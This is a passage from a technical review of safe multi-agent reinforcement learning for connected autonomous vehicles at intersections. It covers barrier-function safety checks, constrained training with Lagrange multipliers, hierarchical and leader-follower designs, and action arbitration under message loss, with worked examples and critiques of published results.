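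The assumption that vehicles cooperate fails in mixed traffic. A human-driven vehicle does not broadcast its route, so a CAV cannot calculate where that vehicle would stop. The human driver has no share of the budget and may accelerate when the filter predicts braking. The safe-start assumption also fails, because a driver can pull out of a driveway or change lanes into a position where a collision is already unavoidable.

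Stopping is then no longer always safe for a CAV. In the proof, a stopped vehicle is out of danger because all other vehicles have stopped too. A CAV that stops in the middle of an intersection can still be hit by a driver who fails to stop.

A filter could instead prepare for everything a human driver might do, but it would then have to reserve a lot of road for that driver. In the reservation example, a car 30 m from the conflict point at 10 m/s occupies it from 3.0 to 3.5 s if it keeps its speed. If its driver may accelerate at 3 m/s² or brake at any time, the car could arrive as early as 2.2 s or stop on the conflict point and stay there. A CAV on the crossing route would have to clear the point within 2.2 s or wait until the other car had gone.

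According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often settle for a weaker standard, legal or passive safety, under which the vehicle is not held responsible for unavoidable collisions caused by others. This makes a proof possible, but the proof does not rule out collisions with human drivers. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic to future work.

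## Building safety limits into training

Researchers can also train the policy under an explicit safety limit, so that it needs less correction from a filter on the road. With a collision penalty, the designer chooses the size of the penalty and learns only after training how often the policy crashes. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer sets the acceptable level of risk, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the policy within it.

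### From a limit to a price

A CMDP adds a cost, a second number that the simulator returns at each step and keeps separate from the reward. The cost might be 50 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Write J_R for a policy's expected total reward, J_C for its expected total cost and d for the limit. The problem is then to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

Most methods replace the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a nonnegative number that puts a price on each unit of cost. (It is unrelated to the λ in the CBF condition.) The Lagrangian combines the two totals:

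L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

Suppose an opponent picks the λ that minimizes L for any given policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the lowest L the opponent can reach is J_R, at λ = 0. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_R among those that stay within the limit.

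Training approximates this contest by alternating between the two sides. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, then moves λ a small step in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step of size α gives

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Suppose the collision cost is 50, the limit is 5, α is 0.1 and λ starts at 1, with no discounting. If 16 of the first 100 trips end in a collision, J_C is 8 and λ rises to 1 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 1.3. Each collision now takes 1.3 × 50 = 65 points off the objective instead of 50. If 6 of the next 100 trips end in a collision under the updated policy, J_C is 3 and λ falls to 1.3 + 0.1 × (3 − 5) = 1.1, which lowers the penalty to 55 points.

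While the multiplier λ stays fixed, training is ordinary reinforcement learning with a collision penalty. In the earlier example of two vehicles tied at the stop line, a crash limit of 2 percent would make λ rise until the penalty reached about 3,000 points, ten times its original value.

When several vehicles share a cost, the algorithm also has to determine whose actions caused it. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the cost among vehicles and moments when it updates their policies, but uses the undivided total to update the multiplier. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent keeps its own multiplier, and the agents use the average of these multipliers when they choose actions.

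### What a limit on the average permits

In the example above, λ stops changing when exactly one trip in ten ends in a collision. The policy then satisfies the constraint, because the constraint applies to the average over all trips.

An average crash rate can also obscure which situations are dangerous. Suppose another driver runs a red light on one trip in a hundred. A policy that always crashes on those trips and never on the others meets a crash limit of 1 percent, although it has not learned to avoid drivers who run red lights.

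Setting the limit d to zero does not solve the problem in practice, because J_C − d could then never be negative. λ would rise after every batch with a collision and never fall, which would push the policy towards never entering the intersection.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, instead require safety in every state the vehicle passes through. Each state then needs its own multiplier, or penalty weight, which a neural network computes from the state. They argue that using a single multiplier for all states tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones.

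Multipliers of either kind tend to oscillate because λ responds to the costs of recent trips and so lags behind the policy. It stays too low while collisions mount, then overshoots and makes the vehicles overcautious. When a network sets the multiplier, raising it in one state also changes it in similar states that may be safe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, before the multiplier has caught up. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, but this does not rule out violations during training.

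### Two partial solutions from 2020

In an early intersection experiment, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained one central policy with a safety constraint to set the accelerations of three vehicles on fixed routes (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*). The vehicles drove at 6 to 14 m/s, so none could stop.

The method adds a third network, which estimates future cost, to the actor and critic. At each update it solves a small optimisation problem instead of slowly adjusting a multiplier. The solution is the policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost below the limit and the new policy close to the old one. Sometimes no such change exists, typically because the data came from a dangerous situation. Several learners therefore explore in parallel, and only those with a solvable problem contribute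 to the policy update. If no learner has a solvable problem, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces the cost.

As in the example above, a collision cost 50 and the limit was 5. The method held the average cost near the limit, while ordinary PPO ended at about 30. If a run ends at its first collision, and ignoring discounting, the vehicles crashed in roughly one run in ten with the method and six in ten with PPO. Wen and colleagues treat a cost close to the limit as better than one well below it, because caution slows the vehicles down. They describe the method as guaranteeing the safety constraint during learning, but that constraint still allows frequent crashes.

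*Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) uses a control barrier function (CBF) check without a cost constraint. The policy controls a single vehicle on a freeway and chooses whether to stay in lane or change left or right. If the chosen action fails the check, the vehicle tries the action with the next-highest estimated value, and it makes an emergency stop if no action passes. With the check, simulated runs lasted their full 2,000 steps. Without it, they ended in a collision almost at once, and even after 2,000 training episodes in the lightest traffic, a lucky run lasted only 18 steps.

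### A constraint and a check together

Han and Miao later worked with Zhang and Wang on the 2022 system from the section on filters, which combines a cost constraint with a CBF check. Zhang, Han and colleagues call the algorithm constrained multi-agent advantage actor-critic. It works as follows:

1. Each CAV collects its own sensor data, messages from CAVs within 100 m and broadcasts from roadside equipment.
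2. An encoder turns the data into a summary of the traffic. One part links each vehicle to its neighbours and its road, and another, a transformer, relates successive moments.
3. The actor gives a probability for each of seven actions: keep lane and speed, change left, change right, brake, or accelerate within one of three throttle ranges.
4. The CBF check removes the unsafe actions, and the vehicle picks one of the rest.
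5. Every 16 steps, each CAV updates its actor, a critic for the reward, a second critic for the cost, and its multiplier. It also averages its policy with those of its neighbours, so the policies stay similar.

The reward is a weighted sum of the CAVs' speeds, with no penalty for a collision. The "cost" is the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the constraint keeps its expected total *above* 10.

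This constraint may have had no effect. The discount factor for the cost is 0.9, so a constant distance of 1 m adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the limit. If the positions are those of the cars' centres, two cars 1 m apart already overlap, so any normal driving would satisfy the limit and the multiplier would stay at its initial value of zero. The constraint is much stricter if the limit applies to the distance at each step. The formulas suggest that it applies to the discounted sum, but the paper does not discuss the choice of 10.

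The tests used CARLA. In the intersection test, three CAVs crossed while a car from the side ran a red light. In the highway test, a car braked hard in front of three CAVs, with one other unconnected vehicle nearby. A harder highway test had five CAVs, four unconnected vehicles and the braking car. The unconnected vehicles followed scripts. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision.

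| Scenario | No CBF check | Check, ordinary network | Check and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20% | 86% | 94% |
| Highway | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Harder highway | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| Intersection, no radio | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| Harder highway, no radio | 0% | 46% | 48% |

The check made by far the largest difference. At the intersection, it raised the collision-free share by 74 percentage points, compared with 8 for the encoder. The encoder's advantage there disappeared when the radio was off, presumably because it had little shared data to process.

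The paper does not give the number of test runs. Every percentage it reports is an even number, which would fit 50 runs per scenario. If so, the encoder's gain at the intersection is a difference of four runs and could be due to chance.

Zhang, Han and colleagues did not test a version without the cost constraint, so the results cannot show that it helped. A version with the constraint but without the check crashed in 80 percent of intersection runs, which suggests that the constraint contributed little on its own.

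It is also unclear how the check dealt with the red-light runner. For every action except a lane change, it considers only the vehicles ahead and behind in the same lane, and a car crossing from the side is not one of these. The check still had a large benefit at the intersection, perhaps because it prevented collisions among the CAVs themselves or treated the crossing car as one ahead.

### Several constraints for one vehicle

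A single constraint may not be enough when avoiding one collision makes another more likely. If a cyclist cuts in front of a car while another car follows closely, braking protects the cyclist but risks a rear-end crash. In training, the constraints against these two collisions push the policy in opposite directions and may partly cancel out.

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains only one vehicle, using a method that gives each constraint a changing weight. The surrounding traffic follows scripts, so the experiments include no multi-agent learning or V2X coordination. They are still relevant here because the traffic is mixed and no filter corrects the policy.

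Each constraint has its own multiplier, λ, which follows the update rule above. The algorithm multiplies it by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. With the published settings, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division problems, the weight follows from

w / (1 − w) = λ × e^ρ × e^(3Δ)

The priority ρ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for a vehicle alongside and −2 for the one behind. Δ measures the present danger by combining any current violation with an estimate of how much more future cost the action will cause than the policy's average action.

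Suppose λ is 1 for both the cyclist and the rear vehicle, and braking late gives a Δ of 0.5 for the cyclist and 0.2 for the rear vehicle. The weights are then 0.82 for the cyclist's constraint and 0.20 for the rear vehicle's, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method would give both a weight of 1. Because the cyclist's constraint counts about four times as much, training shifts towards earlier braking.

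Lian and colleagues call the method Bayesian because it combines a prior (λ and ρ) with current evidence (Δ) in the form of Bayes' rule. They design both formulas rather than estimate the probabilities from data, so in practice the method is a weighting rule.

They tested it in CARLA at a four-way intersection with traffic lights. A cyclist ran the red light, sometimes after pretending to yield. One car followed 1 m behind the learning vehicle, and another drove alongside and could change lanes. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision with the cyclist and with each car.

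| Training method | All collisions | Cyclist | Rear vehicle | Side vehicle | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraints | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 14.7 s |
| PPO with standard multipliers | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 17.9 s |
| Best other multiplier method (CRPO) | 16.5% | 9% | 1% | 6.5% | 16.7 s |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 16.9 s |

PPO's reward already included a 100-point collision penalty, so the constraints did something that penalty did not. The priorities also reduced collisions. When Lian and colleagues gave all three road users the same ρ, the collision rate doubled to 18 percent, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2 to 9 percent. The main drawback was a rougher ride, with the highest average jerk of any method tested.

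The policy nevertheless exceeded its safety limits. Each collision counted as 50 toward a limit of 0.1 for each road user, which allows a collision in one of every 500 runs (0.2 percent). The measured rates were 10 to 20 times higher. The sample was also small. With 9 collisions in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 16 percent. The scenario was deliberately dangerous, so these rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

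### Turning the barrier condition into a reward

Multipliers adjust the penalty for a collision, but collisions are rare and come too late for the vehicle to correct its action. In their May 2026 paper, Xu and Alrifaee instead use the CBF condition to score every action during training. They evaluate the condition on the vehicles' proposed actions and convert the result into a penalty, without solving a QP or changing the actions.

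ψ is the amount by which the actions satisfy the condition, so a negative ψ is a violation. The penalty is zero if ψ ≥ 0. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the violation, reaching its maximum of 1 when the violation equals a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose two vehicles are 0.50 m apart and the condition lets the gap shrink by a tenth in one step, to 0.45 m. If their actions would reduce it to 0.40 m, ψ is −0.05. With a threshold of 0.20, the penalty is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.04, it is already at its maximum. (The distances are small because the experiment simulated miniature vehicles with a top speed of 1 m/s.)

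Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with two common alternatives. A distance reward penalises vehicles for being close, even if they are moving apart. A time-to-collision reward assumes constant speeds, so it does not immediately reflect that a vehicle has begun to brake. The CBF reward depends directly on the actions.

Xu and Alrifaee used multi-agent PPO to train policies with a range of thresholds for each reward. They tested the policies at a simulated four-way intersection where all vehicles were CAVs. Each policy's score over 60 s was the number of vehicles that reached their exits, minus the number of collisions and a small deduction for rough driving. The last column gives the average size of the correction that a CBF filter would have made to the policy with the best score.

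| Safety reward | Average score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The main advantage of the CBF reward was that it needed little tuning. It has one safety threshold, while the others have two, and it gave a positive score at every value tested. The time-to-collision reward did almost as well with good settings. Both rewards had their best results at the edge of their tested ranges, so a wider search might have improved either one and changed the gap between them.

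The scores do not show how safe the policies were, because nine exits with no collisions score the same as 19 exits with ten collisions. In the November 2026 experiments, which counted collisions separately, a reward based on a one-step control barrier function (CBF) had no consistent advantage over one based on time to collision.

The May reward may also be too weak against a single dangerous neighbour. It averages the penalties over all other vehicles, and this average makes up only a third of the safety reward. With ten vehicles, the worst possible violation towards one neighbour lowers a vehicle's reward by about 0.04 points per step, while driving at full speed adds 0.1. The later reward from Xu and colleagues uses the worst violation instead of the average, so harmless neighbours no longer reduce the penalty.

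### Taking the filter away

The methods differ most in what would protect the vehicles if the run-time filter failed or a designer left it out. A cost constraint and a CBF reward act only through the policy. The multiplier, cost critic and penalty are absent on the road, so nothing enforces the limit if drivers behave differently from those in training. The only protection left is what the policy has learned, and with BAP-SRL, collisions occurred in 9 percent of the dangerous test runs.

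A policy trained behind a safety check can still depend on that check when training ends. At the end of training, the check in Han and Miao's system was still changing 4,416 actions per run in the lightest traffic and 242,976 in the heaviest. If every vehicle made a decision at every step, that is about 2 and 13 percent of all decisions. The algorithm stored only the executed actions, so the policy received no examples of what its rejected actions would have led to.

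The 2022 system has the same weakness, since its vehicles never carry out an action that the check has removed. Zhang, Han and colleagues trained a separate version without the check, which had a 20 percent collision-free rate, but they did not train a policy with the check and then switch it off. Such a policy might do better than the separate version because it learned from longer and more successful runs. It might also do worse because, unlike Xu and colleagues, they did not penalize corrections during training.

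## Upper levels that choose the manoeuvre or move first

In HARL, both levels act on the same quantity, the vehicle's speed. Most other hierarchical designs give the two levels different kinds of decision, and papers use "upper" and "lower" for at least four divisions of work:

| Division | Upper level | Lower level | If the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing pushes on speed | Raises the vehicle's speed | Mostly reduces it | The vehicle executes the sum |
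| Skill and execution | Chooses a manoeuvre, such as yielding | Sets steering and acceleration | The lower level's safety conditions take priority |
| Leader and follower | One vehicle commits to an action | Another vehicle responds | The follower has to adapt |
| Network and intersection | Sets routes or the size of vehicle groups | Sets the crossing order | The lower level delays some vehicles |

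A leader and a follower are separate vehicles, while a skill policy and its execution policy run in the same vehicle. Showing that one of these divisions prevents collisions is therefore only weak evidence that the others do.

### Choosing a skill and carrying it out

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) gives each vehicle five skills: cruise, speed up, yield, change lane left and change lane right. The upper-level policy uses the vehicle's own observations to pick a skill. The lower-level policy then sets steering and acceleration at every step until the skill reaches its goal, such as a fixed drop in speed, or runs out of time. When a vehicle's skill ends, that vehicle chooses again while the others continue with theirs.

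The upper level learns to choose skills that maximise the combined reward of all vehicles, which covers travel time, energy, lane keeping and collisions. A skill lasts many steps, so the algorithm credits it with all the reward *R* that arrives while it runs. If the skill lasts *k* steps and leads to situation *s′*, its value is

R + γᵏV(s′)

If every skill lasted 20 steps, a 300-step trip would need 15 upper-level decisions instead of 300. This makes it easier to work out which decision led to a good or bad result.

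The lower level learns to carry out each skill smoothly. At every step it solves a QP with one strict CBF condition for each nearby vehicle and for the road edges. Another condition pulls the vehicle towards the skill's target speed or heading, but the solution may violate it with a penalty. Suppose the upper level chooses "speed up" while another car is crossing ahead, and the CBF conditions require braking of at least 1 m/s². The vehicle brakes, misses its target speed and eventually gets a new skill.

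The lower-level network outputs the settings of the QP rather than the acceleration itself. These settings include how fast a gap may shrink and how large the safety circle around each vehicle is. The network's reward favours gentle, centred driving that stays close to the target. It also includes a share of the upper level's advantage, so that the skills the network learns also benefit the group.

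Ahmad and colleagues prove that vehicles stay safe if they start safe and always satisfy the CBF conditions. The proof does not show that the QP always has a solution, so it leaves recursive feasibility open. The conditions also rely on a simplified model of the car, while the simulator, MetaDrive, uses a physics engine.

### One intersection among five environments

The main tests used five MetaDrive environments in which every vehicle was self-driving. Only one is an ordinary intersection. Another is a roundabout, which also has conflicting routes, and the other three are stretches of road where lanes join or split.

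The baselines were independent PPO, independent PPO with gradually increasing traffic, a method with a central critic that summarises the neighbours by their average, and CoPo, which learns how much weight to give to neighbours' rewards. The table gives the share of vehicles that reached their destinations. The last two columns are for versions in which Ahmad and colleagues replaced the upper policy with random choices, or the lower level with a learned controller without CBF conditions.

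| Environment | Vehicles | Best baseline | HMARL-CBF | Random skills, with CBFs | Learned skills, no CBFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 97% | 86% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Merging road | 15 | 48% | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 99% | 65% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The paper uses "success rate" and "safety rate" almost interchangeably, but a vehicle can fail by crashing, leaving the road or getting stuck until its time runs out, so the 3 percent failure rate at the intersection is not a collision rate. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes there from 3.5 to 3.25 m, the success rate fell to 90 percent, partly because vehicles got stuck while changing lanes. With 40 vehicles instead of 30, the success rate was 94 percent.

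A heavier collision penalty did not close the gap. In the bottleneck, multiplying the safety penalties by five raised independent PPO's success from 9 to 58 percent, but multiplying them by ten raised it only to 18 percent. CoPo got slightly worse with each increase.

The last two columns of the table show that the CBF conditions accounted for most of the success. Vehicles that picked skills at random still got through the intersection 86 percent of the time. Learning to pick them added 11 percentage points there and 31 at the roundabout. It also cut the paper's travel-time measure, which divides the average time by the success rate, from 574 to 317 steps at the intersection.

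Ahmad and colleagues also trained a single-level MAPPO policy without CBFs, and it scored zero in every environment. This is not strong evidence for the hierarchy, because independent PPO also has only one level and scored 72 percent at the intersection. The zero probably reflects a problem in training that particular policy. They report no results for a single-level policy with CBF conditions, which would have been the most useful comparison.

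The CBF conditions alone were not sufficient either. When the QP's settings were fixed at the ends of their ranges instead of learned, no vehicle succeeded at the intersection. It is unclear from this result whether the vehicles crashed or stood still.

Separating skills from their execution allows the skills to be reused. Ahmad and colleagues trained skills at the intersection, then trained only a new upper policy for the roundabout. The new policy reached 96 percent with the reused skills, compared with 99 percent for skills learned at the roundabout.

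### Why moving first settles the order

A list of skills does not determine which of two vehicles should yield. Suppose vehicles A and B approach on crossing routes, and each must choose "go" or "yield" without knowing the other's choice. As in the earlier examples, crossing at once is worth 50 points, crossing after a wait is worth 35, and a crash costs 300. If both yield, suppose each ends up with 20, because both have lost time and still have to settle the order. A's points come first:

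| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −300, −300 | 50, 35 |
| **A yields** | 35, 50 | 20, 20 |

"A goes, B yields" and "B goes, A yields" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither vehicle can do better by changing only its own action. The table gives no basis for choosing between them, and if each vehicle plays its part in the equilibrium that is better for it, both go and they crash.

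In a third equilibrium, each vehicle goes with a probability of about 8 percent and averages only 21 points. Both vehicles would do better in either of the other two equilibria, including the vehicle that yields.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action first, taking into account how the follower will respond. The follower observes that action and picks its best response. If A leads and goes, B's best response is to yield, and A gets 50. If A yields, B goes and A gets 35. A therefore goes, which leaves only one outcome. If B leads, B goes and A yields.

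Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, train vehicles to play this game. In bilevel optimisation, the leader's optimisation problem contains the follower's problem of finding its best response. Each vehicle also has a limit on its expected safety cost.

Their first algorithm, constrained Stackelberg Q-learning, works when each vehicle has only a few actions to choose from. For each vehicle, neural networks estimate the future reward and cost of every pair of leader and follower actions. The algorithm finds the follower's best response to each action the leader could take. It discards the pairs that exceed the leader's cost limit and picks the remaining pair that is best for the leader. The follower then takes its best action within its own cost limit. With more vehicles, the number of combinations to check would grow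 as quickly as DCL-AIM's joint table.

The second algorithm, CS-MADDPG, is an actor-critic method for continuous throttle control. The follower's network receives the leader's action as an extra input. The leader's update accounts for both the direct effect of an action and its effect through the follower's response. For example, if the follower has learned to brake when the leader accelerates, the leader gets credit for the gap that opens up. Lagrange multipliers enforce the cost limits.

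The leader commits to a throttle value for only one step at a time, and the follower needs that value before choosing its own action in the same step. The value arrives instantly in a simulator, but on the road the leader would have to send it by radio at every step.

### Results with two vehicles

Zheng and Gu tested CS-MADDPG in HighwayEnv at an intersection without traffic lights. The leader always came from the south and the follower from the west, and both went straight. A vehicle earned points for keeping its speed within a set range, plus 10 for finishing first or 5 for finishing second. A collision had a cost of 5.

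CS-MADDPG earned about as much reward as MACPO, a method with safety limits but no leader, and it learned faster and had a slightly better safety rate. Its leader usually crossed first. Zheng and Gu present these results as training curves and don't give a collision percentage for the intersection.

In a test on a merging road, constrained Stackelberg Q-learning had no collisions once training had settled, while Bi-AC, which has a leader and a follower but no safety limit, still crashed about 10 percent of the time. At the intersection, MACPO, which has a safety limit but no leader, did nearly as well as constrained Stackelberg Q-learning. Both comparisons suggest that the safety limit matters more than the order of moves, although two vehicles are the easiest case to coordinate.

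Zheng and Gu also prove that the Q-learning version converges, but they assume that every vehicle has a safe action in every state, which isn't true of a vehicle that is too close to stop in time.

They describe two ways to include more vehicles but tested neither. In the first, several leaders act at the same time, followed by several followers. Two leaders on crossing routes would then face the payoff table above, with no way to select an equilibrium. In the second, the vehicles form a chain in which each responds to all those before it. This settles the order, but the tenth vehicle has to wait for nine messages.

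### Routing above, crossing order below

*A Bi-Level Network-Wide Cooperative Driving Approach Including Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing* (2023) applies a two-level approach to a whole road network. In the upper level, vehicles learn to choose routes that spread traffic across the network, which determines the conflict points each vehicle passes through. In the lower level, a search program decides when vehicles pass through those points by assigning the right of way at each intersection. The paper reports better traffic flow across the network and shorter trips.

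The search is needed because eight vehicles can cross in 40,320 different orders. *Multi-agent Path Finding for Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes two alternatives to crossing in order of arrival. Dynamic resequencing inserts each new vehicle at a suitable place without changing the rest of the order. Monte Carlo tree search periodically replans the order. It builds candidate orders step by step, estimates how well each will turn out and spends most of its time on the promising ones. *Distributed Cooperative Driving in Multi-Intersection Road Networks* (2021) extends the search to several intersections by giving vehicles close to an intersection a different priority from those farther away.

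Shi (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for System-wide Urban Traffic Optimization*, uses three tiers:

1. At each intersection, a policy trained with MAPPO decides how many CAVs from each lane may cross together as a platoon, and which platoons may go. It compares the density of traffic on the incoming and outgoing lanes, and its reward includes the results of neighbouring intersections.
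2. A tree search guided by a neural network schedules the platoons. It starts from a reservation table with up to eight platoons and eight conflict areas, and delays platoons until no times overlap.
3. A fixed calculation gives each CAV the accelerations it needs to arrive on time.

Shi tested the system on morning peak traffic in a SUMO model of Dublin with 1,645 intersections. Every vehicle was a CAV with perfect communication, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists.

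| Control method | Vehicles served | Average travel time | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 42,254 | 236.3 s | 33.1 s |
| Tree search only | 47,332 | 230.1 s | 26.8 s |
| Three tiers, each intersection on its own | 47,541 | 229.5 s | 25.6 s |
| Three tiers, neighbours cooperating | 47,727 | 225.3 s | 20.1 s |
| The same, with extra training in the busiest area | 48,025 | 223.8 s | 18.3 s |

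The tree search alone accounts for 88 percent of the increase in vehicles served, but the top tier accounts for over half of the reduction in waiting times, mostly through cooperation between neighbours.

The thesis's conclusion reports a 125 percent improvement in throughput over traffic lights. This seems to be a ratio mistaken for an increase, because the counts rise from 37,905 to 47,727, or by 26 percent. The traffic-light baseline for this comparison also had only 30 percent CAVs. The increase is 13 percent over traffic lights when every vehicle is a CAV, as in the table.

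Shi's Dublin results do not include a collision count. The schedules keep platoons apart by design, as long as every vehicle arrives on time, so the experiment measures traffic flow rather than safety.

### Does a hierarchy make learning safer?

Ahmad and colleagues write that their hierarchical design guarantees safety during both training and use, but the guarantee comes from the CBF conditions, which a single-level policy could also use. A hierarchy adds safety only if one level can stop the other from taking a dangerous action.

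In HMARL-CBF, the upper level can choose "speed up" when a car is crossing ahead, and only the lower level can prevent the collision. The lower level cannot choose a different manoeuvre, so the vehicle may spend some time attempting one it cannot safely perform. *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (2025) addresses this by putting a safety correction at both levels, with the upper level's correction taking priority. A separate function can end an unsafe manoeuvre early.

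The system by Lifshits and colleagues has no veto at either level, so its results are better evidence for the hierarchy itself. It had 21 collisions in 900 training episodes, while the two single-level methods had 132 and 147. But the single-level methods also used different learning algorithms, and the hierarchical system began training with only one learning vehicle. A single-level version of PPO with the same rewards and training stages would have separated the effect of the hierarchy from these differences.

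The lower level may also be unable to carry out the upper level's choice. In Shi's design, if the search cannot find a schedule in time, the platoons cross in order of arrival, at lower speeds and with larger gaps. A Stackelberg leader has no such fallback. If the leader goes, expecting the follower to yield, when the follower is 6 m from the conflict point and travelling at 10 m/s, the follower cannot stop in time. Even braking at 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 m. The leader therefore has to check that the follower can still yield before it goes.

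These methods also need a way to choose which vehicle leads. Zheng and Gu assign the role by approach road, and Shi has a scheduler at each intersection choose. Without a scheduler, CAVs could use a rule such as priority to the right, but a lost or delayed message could leave both vehicles acting as the leader. In the payoff table, two leaders lose 300 points each, while two followers still get 20. A CAV that is unsure of its role should therefore follow.

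A human driver has not agreed to any role and does not receive the leader's action. If the driver fails to yield one time in ten, the CAV averages 15 points by going first, less than it would get if both vehicles yielded.

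## Checking proposed actions against other vehicles and a planner

A leader and a follower avoid a conflict by acting one after the other. CAVs can also propose their actions at the same time and have a program check the combination before any of them moves.

The check is needed because proposals that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In the reservation example, two CAVs on crossing routes are 30 m and 33 m from a conflict point, both moving at 10 m/s, and their time slots overlap. The nearer CAV proposes to give way by slowing to 7.5 m/s, so that it occupies the point from 4.0 to 4.7 s, after the farther CAV has left at 3.8 s. The farther CAV also proposes to give way, by slowing to 9 m/s, so that it occupies the point from 3.7 to 4.2 s, after the nearer CAV has left at 3.5 s. Each proposal works if the other vehicle keeps its speed, but if both slow down, their slots overlap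 from 4.0 to 4.2 s and they collide.

Two designs from late 2026 handle such cases differently. In SIGN-MAPPO, each CAV broadcasts its proposed action and compares it with those it has received from other CAVs. In CoopDistill, a program simulates all the proposed actions together and compares the outcome with that of a conventional planner.

### How SIGN-MAPPO turns "go" into "stop"

In Fan and colleagues' system, the CAV at the head of each lane chooses between stop and go once it is within 55 m of the stop line. It repeats the choice every 0.1 s, about 40 times on the way to the line at 50 km/h. Each time, it goes through the following steps:

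1. It builds a graph of the traffic from the latest records it holds. The graph covers up to three vehicles per incoming lane and links those whose routes cross or that follow one another. A roadside unit broadcasts the positions and speeds of human-driven vehicles.
2. A small network processes up to 30 past records of each human-driven vehicle. It estimates how likely the vehicle is to move, to enter the intersection within 1 s, and to have an aggressive driver.
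3. An attention network, shared by all CAVs, uses the graph and these estimates to propose stop or go.
4. The CAV broadcasts its proposal with a timestamp and stores the latest proposal it has received from each of the others.
5. An arbitration rule decides whether a proposal to go may stand.

A proposal to stop always stands. If a CAV proposes to go, it ranks its request among the other "go" requests it has received and checks them from highest to lowest. It accepts each request whose route and timing do not conflict with those of a request it has already accepted, and changes the rest to "stop". CAVs on compatible routes can therefore cross together.

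The ranking uses the priority

P = 0.4*w* + 0.3*q* + 0.2*r* + 0.1(1 − *d*)

where *w* is the vehicle's waiting time, *q* the number of vehicles on its approach, *r* a comparison of that number with the busiest conflicting approach, and *d* the distance to the stop line, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose CAV A has been waiting at the line with six vehicles on its approach, which gives *w* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0. Its priority is 0.60. CAV B is still moving, 18 m from the line, with four vehicles on its approach. With *w* = 0, *q* = 0.4, *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.33, its priority is 0.27. If both propose to go on conflicting routes, A goes and B stops.

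Human-driven vehicles send no requests, so the rule treats them separately. It considers any human-driven vehicle that is already in the intersection, or that is near it and moving or accelerating fast enough. If that vehicle's predicted time in the conflict area overlaps with the CAV's, the CAV stops. This check uses only position and motion. Estimates of the driver's intentions affect the action the policy proposes, but not the check.

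Because the rule could leave every CAV waiting, it rechecks the rejected requests when it has rejected all of them and the queues persist. It may then let one proceed if that request passes the checks for overlap and for human-driven vehicles.

The policy also learns from the rule during training. It gains reward when the rule leaves a "go" unchanged and loses reward when the rule changes a "go" to "stop". Early in training, an extra loss pushes the policy towards the action the rule would recommend. Unlike the full-state critic in standard MAPPO, the critic has access only to the records of the CAV it is evaluating, so training is centralised only in that all CAVs pool their experience.

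### A lost message

Suppose A has been proposing "stop" while it waits and now switches to "go", but the message does not reach B. B's stored record for A is still "stop". The rule compares B's request only with other "go" requests, so B finds no competitor and keeps its "go". A has received B's request, but it ranks itself first and also keeps its "go". Both CAVs enter the intersection, even though each has applied the rule correctly to the data it has.

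The effect of a lost message depends on how soon B gets the next one. At 50 km/h, B covers 1.4 m per decision and needs 16.1 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². After one lost message, B is 16.6 m from the line and can still stop there, but after two it is 15.2 m away and can't. If the radio loses each message independently with a 10 percent chance, the chance of two losses in a row is 1 percent. If it loses half of them, the chance is 25 percent.

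Stale traffic data can have the same effect even when no proposal is lost. Suppose A's priority rises from 0.48 to 0.51 because another car joins its queue, while B's is 0.50. If B has not received the update, each CAV ranks itself first. Stale data can also lead each CAV to rank the other first, so that both stop until the rejected requests are reviewed under the rule.

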